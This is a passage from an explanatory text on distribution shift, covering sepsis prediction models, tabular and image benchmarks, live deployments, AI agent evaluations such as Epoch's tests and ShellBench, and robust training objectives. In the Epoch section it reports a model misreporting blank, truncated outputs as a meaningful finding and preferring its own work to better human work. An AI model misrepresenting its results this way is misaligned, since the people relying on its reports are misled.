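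The definition of sepsis explains more of the gap. Epic had identified cases by billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of those researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and less useful to hospitals. The two evaluations differed in hospital, years and definition of sepsis, so the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 does not measure the effect of moving the model to a new hospital alone.

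Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, kept the hospital, the patients and the definition of sepsis fixed and varied only which scores counted. Across 77,582 stays at Michigan, the AUC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge. It was 0.62 when they stopped once a patient met the sepsis criteria, and 0.47 when they also stopped at the first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. In 85% of the sepsis cases, that sign came before the patient met the criteria.

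Much of the model's apparent performance probably came from information that doctors had entered because they already suspected sepsis. Scores from early in a stay are also based on fewer test results, which could lower the AUC even if the model did not rely on doctors' suspicions. Testing the model at another hospital would not expose such reliance, because doctors everywhere order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. When Becker's Hospital Review asked for comment, Epic cited published reports that the model had improved outcomes for patients. Those reports concern how hospitals use the model, and a badly timed score could still be useful if it prompted staff to act sooner.

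A model's performance also depends on the patients it is used on. A 2023 study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals found that the Epic sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. This may be because very sick patients without sepsis resemble those who have it. The three factors tend to occur together, so nine hospitals are too few to tell which matters most.

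*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's figures for several of its models with the average in outside studies.

| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Average AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
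| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

In the first row, the model kept its average score at new hospitals, but its results at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. The end-of-life figure partly reflects which patients were studied. Two of the three outside studies covered only cancer patients, who are more alike than patients in general and so harder to rank. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or older, and its AUC was 0.82.

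### A second version of the alarm

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of one weighted sum, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Both versions were tested on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis, which makes this comparison much more informative than one between separate studies.

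Health systems needed different alert levels to catch the same share of sepsis cases. To catch 60%, the University of Michigan would have needed to send an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A hospital that copied another's alert level could therefore get far more alarms, or miss far more cases, than it expected. Even with the level set separately for each system, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

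All four systems had tuned the model first, so Wong and colleagues could not tell how well it would perform without tuning. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. Its AUC was 0.86 when evaluated once per stay, which suggests it ranked patients about as well as the tuned versions did.

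When they judged every score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. The usual method takes the highest score in the last eight hours before sepsis for patients who develop it, but the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This discards earlier false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis, and clinicians could not select scores this way because they don't know in advance when sepsis will begin. The lower AUC is more relevant to a nurse who must respond to each alert, while the higher one suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch.

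### Records in a table

In tabular data, each row describes one case, such as a loan application, and the columns record details such as income, debts and the sum requested. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) collected 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks that use such data and tested 19 types of model on people or institutions outside the training group. The table gives the change in accuracy for a well-tuned standard model on six of the tasks.

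| Prediction | What sets the new data apart | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pupil will answer the next question correctly | School | −34.5 |
| Whether a borrower will repay a home-equity loan | Outside estimate of the borrower's risk | −22.6 |
| Whether a person on a low income has public health insurance | Disability | −14.5 |
| Whether a person has diabetes | Race | −4.5 |
| Whether a person voted for president | Region | −2.6 |
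| Whether a worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | −1.3 |

Performance fell by less than three points in each of the three tasks that tested models on a new region. It fell far more when the loan model was tested on borrowers with a different level of risk. But Gardner and colleagues only included tasks in which standard models showed a clear gap, so their list can't be used to estimate how often a shift reduces performance.

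Much of the loss went with a change in how common each answer was. To see how this can happen, suppose a loan model is right about 95% of those who will repay and 50% of those who will default. If 10% of applicants default, its accuracy is

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 50% = 90.5%

If 40% default, it is

0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 50% = 77%

The model recognizes each group exactly as well as before. It has lost 13.5 points because the group it finds difficult has grown.

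Across all tasks and models, a formula with two inputs, accuracy on the original data and the change in the proportion of answers, explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new data. But the second input has only one value per task, so the formula relies on only 15 values of it. Most of the outliers it has to explain come from four tasks with large changes. A bank also couldn't use the formula in advance without estimating how many new applicants will default. The correlation does not show that the change in proportions caused the losses in accuracy, since methods designed to withstand such changes did not remove the gaps.

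WhyShift, a benchmark published by Jiashuo Liu and colleagues in 2023, examines why models perform worse under distribution shift. The team separated covariate shift from concept shift in tabular data and found that concept shift was more common. In one example, models learn to predict income from census data in California and are then tested on data from Puerto Rico. Most of the drop in performance comes from concept shift, meaning that income relates differently to recorded details such as education and occupation.

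To separate concept shift from differences in population, analysts compare people whose recorded details occur in both places. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of people at home and 20% in the new place. Analysts first reweight the home data towards the kinds of people found in both places, and the error becomes 12%. They then measure the error on the same mix of people in the new place, and it is 18%. The 6-point rise from 12% to 18% comes from concept shift, because the inputs match but the correct answers differ more often from what the model learned. The other 4 points, from 10% to 12% and from 18% to 20%, come from differences in who lives in each place.

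Concept shift in this sense may only reflect a column missing from the table. Two people with the same degree and job may earn different amounts because they speak different languages. If the table recorded language, the same difference would count as covariate shift, and the remedy would be to collect another fact about each person instead of new labels. Like other uses of weighting, the method gives no information about inputs that exist in only one of the two places, such as pages in a bank's new layout.

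### Predicting the score elsewhere

Gardner and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy on data like the training data and accuracy on data from new settings. This figure combines 15 tasks, so it partly reflects that some tasks are easier than others in every setting. It does not directly show whether the more accurate of two models for one task will remain more accurate in a new setting, which a bank needs to know when choosing a model to use in a new region.

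Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined this for images in *Accuracy on the Line*. For each shift, they trained many models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, on the same distribution and plotted their accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on new data. Like Recht and colleagues with ImageNet, they measured accuracy in standard deviations on a normal curve. The points often formed an almost straight line.

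For example, one task was to classify satellite images, with familiar images from 2002 to 2013 and new ones from 2016 to 2018. Each model's score was its accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst. The line explained 98% of the variation among 162 models. Larger training sets and longer training moved models along the line but rarely off it. The fit was looser for wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, where the line explained 88% of the variation among pretrained networks and 54% among networks trained from scratch.

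When the accuracies of different models on the original and new data follow a line, we can partly predict how another model will do on the new data without testing it there. Suppose two models score 84.1% and 93.3% on the original data, which correspond to 1.0 and 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of a normal curve. On the new data they score 69.1% and 84.1%, or 0.5 and 1.0. On the line through these points, every model drops by half a standard deviation, so a third model that scores 97.7% (2.0) on the original data should score 93.3% (1.5) on the new data. The theoretical bounds are much weaker, because they only limit how far apart the two accuracies can be.

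Fitting the line still requires correct answers for some of the new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) avoids this by comparing how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer on familiar inputs and on new ones. On six of the eight datasets, this agreement followed nearly the same line as accuracy. On the other two, neither formed a good line, so a poor fit for agreement is a useful warning that accuracy may not follow a line either. But because the method doesn't use correct answers, it would miss a change in them, such as one caused by a lower debt limit at the bank.

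### When the line breaks

One of the exceptions is Camelyon17, a collection of breast-cancer tissue images from several hospitals. A model has to decide whether each image contains tumour, and hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on a new one. Pretraining on ordinary photographs did not narrow the gap between the two scores. Varying the training images strongly reduced the spread of scores at the new hospital but did not eliminate it.

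*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases of the opposite trend on Camelyon17 and four of five other datasets, where models that did better on data from the training distribution did worse on data from other distributions. Similarly, the five pneumonia networks from Zech and colleagues ranked in opposite orders on the Indiana images and the combined images. Those networks were not all trained on the same distribution, so they illustrate the problem but are not another case of the same finding.

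Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that such a reversal can happen when some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many features irrelevant to the answer. They proved that a simple linear classifier must then have a large error on new data under certain conditions, and they observed the reversal in artificial and real datasets. A larger training set did not prevent it and could make it worse. Hospital data often have both defects, since labels may come from software that processes doctors' reports and every scanner leaves its own traces in the image.

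A hospital can check for a drop in accuracy with fairly few of its own cases. If a model correctly classifies 90% of 400 independent tissue samples, the margin of error is about three percentage points. That is much smaller than the largest differences on Camelyon17, where models with equal scores at the training hospitals differed by as much as 45 points at the new hospital.

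## Systems in live use and on real work

Validating a model on stored records tests it on inputs that somebody has already collected. In live use, the inputs depend on what people do at the time, such as how a nurse takes a photograph, how a patient describes pain or where a road crew places cones. The model may never receive the information it needs, or its user may not act on a correct answer. Studies of live use can catch these failures but seldom isolate the cause.

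### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but early treatment often prevents this. Thailand screens for the damage by photographing patients' eyes, but it has few specialists to read the photographs. Google developed a neural network to read them. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports that the network was as accurate as specialists on 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme, all of them clear enough to assess.

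Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 photographs nurses submitted in the first six months. Only two of the clinics had a screening room staff could darken, and many photographs came out too dim or blurred. This is covariate shift, because a dim photograph changes how the retina looks but not what disease the patient has.

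The system gave no wrong diagnosis in these cases. Google's engineers had designed it to reject poor photographs, because a patient with eye disease who is told that all is well could lose their sight. But a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected a photograph that they thought they could read themselves, although Beede and colleagues also found that nurses varied in their ability to read them.

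An accuracy figure based only on gradable photographs leaves out patients whose photographs the system rejects. If a system rejects 21% of photographs and is right about 95% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for only 75% of all photographs (0.95 × 0.79). Similarly, if a bank's software sends blurred scans to a clerk, its error rate may look excellent even as the clerk has more scans to process.

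The failure was specific to the conditions in which nurses took photographs, and the system did well in a larger study. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in the Thai programme between December 2018 and March 2020, and a specialist checked every image. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Clinics referred 31.5% of patients to specialists, including those with ungradable photographs or poor vision.

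### Members of the public with a medical problem

With a chatbot, the user decides what to tell the model and what to do with the reply. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested both steps in a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the British public. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do next, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search.

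When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right next step in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was more likely than these users to name a relevant condition and did about as well at choosing the next step.

Much of the loss came from users giving the models incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. Across all the conversations, models mentioned a relevant condition roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, compared with 94.9% when they were given the full scenario.

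Users then lost even more, because half or more of those who received a relevant suggestion left it out of their final answer. The models suggested a little over two conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were right, and users without medical training had no good way to pick between them.

This trial is stronger evidence than most studies of live use because it had a control group. Without one, a low score could just mean that the scenarios were hard for lay people. Participants with access to a model that had the right knowledge did not do measurably better than the control group. However, they were acting out a scenario, and a person with a real headache knows more about their symptoms and has more reason to keep asking questions.

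Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the user, and it did better than the human participants. Tests with simulated patients, such as MedRoundsQA, may therefore underestimate how much information gets lost with real patients. A newer model may ask better questions than the three in the trial, which date from 2024, but a high score on medical exams would not show that it does.

### Driverless cars and closed lanes

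A developer can reduce the risk of distribution shift by restricting where a system operates. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, limits its cars to the areas and types of road it has prepared them for. Over more than 270 million driverless miles within these limits up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis, which Fortune reported.

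On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and one had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. The company then suspended freeway rides in every city, its second such suspension of the year.

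The ban is consistent with the crash record, because even a very dangerous situation barely affects an average if it is rare. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles. Over 270 million miles they would have 1,080, and cars with 82% fewer would have about 194. If one mile in 10,000 passes a closure, human drivers would have about 0.1 crashes over those 27,000 miles. Even if the cars were 100 times as dangerous as people there, they would have about 11 crashes, a small part of the 194.

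Most of those miles were probably not on freeways either, since Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. The lack of injuries in the closures is also weak evidence of safety. Even if there had been ten such incidents without an injury, the true risk of injury could still be as high as 26% per incident.

A road closure is like a redesigned form. The road and the rule against driving past cones are the same as the day before, but the usual lane no longer leads anywhere safe. Restricting the cars to familiar roads does not prevent this, because a road can change overnight. The incidents alone do not show whether a car misread the cones or recognized them and then responded badly, and the two failures need different repairs. Testing the cars on many staged closures would measure the risk far better than another 100 million ordinary miles.

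### Work graded by an employer's standard

Office work contains many situations that no benchmark includes, and language models now do some of it for hours without help. In its October 2026 round of testing, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

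In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders scored models' work against a list of the qualities that Epoch expects from its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this does not mean 65% of the job is automated, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or returned every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

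A model can do the parts of a task competently and still reach a wrong conclusion. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities. Mehta's limit of 24 tokens could produce the same misleading result in a test of prompt formats, so human researchers can make this mistake too. An employer would still expect someone to check the blank answers before writing the conclusion.

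Newer models took part in the November round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, but none of the six met Epoch's standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, kept to their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have caught these faults.

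No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed basic chart-making from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A set that excludes every task models can do will contain only tasks they fail. The leading Claude model's scores are more informative. They rose from 65% to 82% in less than a month, though differences between the two rounds could account for some of the rise.

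The small number of tasks also limits the comparison between models. If a model's scores on 11 tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, its average is uncertain by about 12 points either way. A score of 100% is a demanding target for a first attempt, since even human-written code often failed METR's blind review. Grading first drafts by Epoch's new employees in the same way would show how much of the 18-point shortfall is specific to AI.

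The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in 2025, and the newest models do substantially better.

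The models rank differently on other tests of professional work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but describes it as bad at software engineering.

Neither Epoch's results nor the Remote Labor Index shows that brittleness caused the failures. A model might plan a poor experiment because the request came in an unfamiliar form, or because it is bad at planning experiments in general. To tell which, researchers would have to give it the same task in a different form, which is seldom possible in real work.

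### The same model in five harnesses

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) come closer to such an experiment in *ShellBench*. They kept the tasks the same and changed the harness, the software through which a model reads files and takes actions. Each harness supplies its own instructions and tools, so switching harnesses changes much of what the model receives, while the user's request stays the same.

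The 100 tasks follow patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. Developers built a workspace for each task, typically with 188 files, including emails, receipts, outdated records and sometimes fraudulent messages. Code checked the results of ten tasks. For the other 90, a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged the result against a list of criteria, and an attempt passed only if it met them all.

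Koc and colleagues tested 19 models at three levels of effort, with three attempts at each, or 84,600 attempts in total. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed for some of the models.

| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 63.6 |
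| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.6 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 63.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 45.6 | 45.1 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 34.1 | 27.3 | 33.3 | 35.4 | 19.6 |

For a typical model, the best and worst harnesses differed by 8.3 points. Each percentage in the table comes from 900 attempts, so chance alone would separate the best and worst of five equally good harnesses by no more than about four points on average. The harness therefore has a real effect, though it is much smaller than the 76-point gaps between prompt formats in older models.

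No harness was best for every model. The five harnesses' average scores ranged from 42.2% to 44.7%, but three different models led in at least one harness. All five OpenAI models in the study scored lowest in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes, possibly because OpenAI trains its models with other tools and instructions. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost as low in OpenAI's own Codex, and two of the three Claude models scored highest outside Claude Code, so familiarity with the maker's own harness cannot fully explain the results.

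The effort setting sometimes mattered more than the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of attempts at the lowest setting and 66.4% at the highest, the best result of any model. But Gemini 4 Carbon did four points worse at its highest setting than at its lowest.

### Right restaurant, missing sources

Many ShellBench failures have little to do with finding the right answer. In one task, the assistant had to choose a restaurant for a group. A saved listing showed one restaurant as open, but an email confirmed that it had a private booking that evening. Another restaurant had a table free, but only at a distant branch. The assistant also had to name the files that settled the budget and the timing.

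In a restaurant-selection task reported in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026), 828 of 846 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 220 (26%) passed. Another 518 failed solely because they did not name all the required files. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 87%. Koc concludes that finding information and preserving it through to the final answer are different abilities. That is a fair reading, since the instruction to name the files was explicit, but a user who only needed a restaurant would have been satisfied far more often than the pass rate suggests.

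*Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that omissions of this kind made up 51% of failures in ShellBench's first results, which covered 12 models. Some were more serious than a missing file name. In 646 of 846 attempts at another task, the plan did not account for collecting a child from school. Among the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed a safety criterion.

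The judge also made mistakes. Human annotators, who could not see its verdicts, agreed with 186 of the 198 passes they reviewed but only 64 of the 80 fails. For safety criteria, they confirmed 10 of 17 fails, so the true rate of unsafe work may be lower than reported. All-or-nothing grading magnifies such errors. If the judge wrongly failed 2% of the criteria that an answer met, a flawless answer graded on eight criteria would fail 15% of the time.

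There are other reasons to treat the exact ranking with caution. Claude Opus 5.5, which led FrontierCode 2.0 at launch, came ninth here. The reviewers had used attempts by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to check whether tasks were hard enough, which could count against those two models. GPT-6.1 Sol still came third, but it was also the judge. Archived records reproduce the pass rates for only 79 of the 94 combinations of model and harness.

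In ShellBench, repeated attempts at the same task gave inconsistent results even without distribution shift. Across all combinations of model, harness and effort, 42.9% of single attempts passed. When the same combination attempted a task three times, at least one attempt passed in 59.9% of cases and all three passed in 26.5%. Results were therefore mixed in about a third of cases, although the judge may have caused some of these differences. Testers should measure how often a model fails in the old format before attributing a wrong answer to a new one.

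### Proofs of open problems

Language models make these mistakes with restaurants and school runs, but they have also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

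Nobody had proved the conjecture, so no model can have memorized a proof. A lenient grader or a leaked test cannot explain the result either, because the computer checks the argument itself. The models must have combined known ideas in a way that no training example showed, so they can do more than repeat patterns from their training data.

Proving a new theorem is much harder than answering new questions in an old exam, but it does not show that a model can cope with a changed layout, because the content of the proof is new while its format is familiar. Definitions, lemmas and deductions are common in large collections of text, and developers train models heavily on mathematics. The redesigned bank form is the opposite case, with easy content and a new presentation.

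A model also needs to find a correct proof only once. If it finds one in 1% of its attempts, it has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 independent attempts, and a proof checker can discard the incorrect ones. Someone who asks the same model an equally hard question, with one attempt and no checker, gets a correct answer 1% of the time. Laboratories announce the problems their models have solved, but a list of successes doesn't include a failure rate.

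This suggests that the important difference is whether a computer can check the answer. If it can, reinforcement learning can reliably reward correct attempts during training, and software can reject bad ones in use. Epoch's results fit this explanation, since the models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on work that required judging which experiment was worth running. With a perfect checker to choose among three attempts, the average pass rate on ShellBench would rise from 42.9% to 59.9%.

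Models can still fall well short of top humans on tasks with checkable results. Epoch also tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which every run ends in a clear win or loss. The best models won more than 90% of runs at the basic level. At the hardest level, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Players can't undo a bad decision, so a model can't discard failed attempts during a run as a mathematician can.

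Software also has tests, but progress in it has differed from progress in mathematics. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's software index. Part of the reason may be that tests check software far less completely than Lean checks a proof, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified showed.

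Results from the sequel to Slay the Spire are some further evidence that models can handle unfamiliar material. The sequel came out in 2026, so models have much less information about it than about the original, which is nearly ten years old. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest level, compared with 17% in the original. The sequel's hardest level is easier, so the increase does not mean the model plays the new game better. Still, memorized advice about the old game is unlikely to have produced so many wins on its own.

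The performance gap between checkable and open-ended work may also be shrinking. METR reported in November 2026 that on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, public models can complete ones that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the best models' remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations.

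METR measures the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This is a good way to track growth in ability, but a bank that processes loan applications has short tasks and needs nearly all of them done correctly. A model could double the length of task it completes at that rate without becoming more reliable on a one-page form.

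## Experiments on remedies

If the bank's model misreads the redesigned form, its engineers can change the training objective, add other layouts to the training data, start from a model with broader pretraining, or control which pages reach the model. Each attempt also tests an explanation of the failure. If a new objective fixed the problem with the same data, the old objective would be the cause. If only new data helped, the old data must have lacked something the model needed.

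### Objectives that look for stable cues

Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all training examples, wherever they came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) argues that this throws away useful information. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, shuffling the pictures together hides the difference. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the two sets apart as separate environments and looks for features that predict the answer in the same way in both. In this example, it would favor the cow's shape over the grass, because the link between grass and cows differs between the two countries.

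Let Φ be the part of a network that turns an input into features, w the part that turns features into a prediction, and Rₑ the average loss in environment e. IRM then solves

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best choice for Φ in every environment separately

This is hard to compute, so the practical version replaces the condition with a penalty:

minimize Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

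Here Φ makes the whole prediction and w only scales it. If the slope is zero in an environment, a small change of scale would not reduce the error there. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with a cause X₁, an outcome Y that equals X₁ plus noise, and an effect X₂ that equals Y plus noise. X₁ and the first noise term each have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the second noise term always has a variance of 1. The best weights for predicting Y from X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second, but for a model that uses only X₁, the best weight is 1 in both. Ordinary training relies mostly on X₂, so its error can grow without limit if the relationship between Y and X₂ later changes.

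IRM only works if the shortcut varies between environments. If all 40,000 of the bank's forms have the same layout, position predicts the income equally well throughout the data, so IRM does not penalize the model for using it. In the toy model that finds dates, ordinary training also eliminated the reliance on position once the data included a single example from a second layout.

A small penalty is also weak evidence that a predictor will work under distribution shift. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that follows the ideal rule on almost all training inputs and the ordinary rule on the rest. These exceptions are too rare to affect the penalty much. But if the test distribution is far enough from the training environments, the predictor follows the ordinary rule on most test inputs.

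### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

minimize over models: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

Suppose the bank can choose between two models. The first misclassifies 2% of regular earners and 20% of seasonal workers, and the second misclassifies 4% and 5%. If 5% of applicants are seasonal workers, ordinary training selects the first model because its average error is lower, 2.9% against 4.1%. Group DRO selects the second because its error on the worst group is lower, 5% against 20%. If seasonal workers become 30% of applicants, the first model's error rises to 7.4% and the second's only to 4.3%.

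Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on three datasets with known shortcuts. The table gives each method's accuracy on the group where it did worst, taking the best result across the training settings they tried.

| Task and shortcut | Smallest group in training | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird; background | 56 of 4,795 | 60.0% | 86.0% |
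| Blond or dark hair; gender | 1,387 of 162,770 | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another; words such as "never" | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Group DRO's gains depend on stopping the network from fitting its training data perfectly. A network that gets every training example right has almost no loss in any group, so it has almost nothing more to learn from the worst one. On the hair task, group DRO did no better than ordinary training without early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights. These settings can hurt ordinary training, so the fairest comparison uses each method's best setting. Using early stopping for both methods exaggerates the benefit, with worst-group accuracy on the bird task of 6.7% for ordinary training and 86.0% for group DRO. When each method uses its best setting, average accuracy on the bird task falls from 97.3% with ordinary training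 to 93.2% with group DRO.

This is strong evidence that the training objective matters when a known group is rare. But someone has to identify the groups and label every training example with its group. The guarantee also covers only new mixtures of those groups, so it does not extend to a layout absent from training.

### Tests on unfamiliar sources

In 2020, researchers were proposing many training objectives to help models handle data from entirely new sources, often testing them with different networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed from seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They held out one domain at a time and trained on the others, using ordinary training and eight alternatives. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each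 method and held-out domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

The main difficulty is choosing among the 20 combinations, since nobody has correct answers from a domain that has not yet appeared. The first two columns of scores below use settings chosen on the training domains, while the last column uses settings chosen with answers from the test domain. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits, tinted so that the link between colour and answer changes from one domain to the next.

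| Method | Average of seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, settings chosen with test-domain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| CORAL (matches the statistics of features across domains) | 67.2 | 51.7 | 57.6 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. IRM scored slightly below ordinary training, and most of the gap came from one dataset, DomainNet. The last column shows that IRM could learn a much better rule on Colored MNIST, but scores on the training domains didn't identify the settings that did so, because relying on colour raises those scores.

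Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. On one that contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute these gains to a larger network, randomly altered training images and careful tuning. They don't claim that the alternatives can never help, and the same improvements might benefit some of those methods. DomainBed tests new domains rather than new mixtures of known groups, so their result doesn't contradict that of Sagawa and colleagues.

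Gardner and colleagues found much the same with tables of records. None of the 19 model types consistently beat well-tuned decision trees. Some robust methods narrowed the gap between familiar and new data, but mostly by doing worse on the familiar data. A model whose accuracy falls from 84% to 80% in a new region has a smaller gap than one that falls from 90% to 80%, but a bank that switched to it would lose accuracy in its original region and gain none in the new one. Only 10 of the 15 tasks had the two or more training groups that methods such as IRM require, and the home-equity loan task was not one of them.

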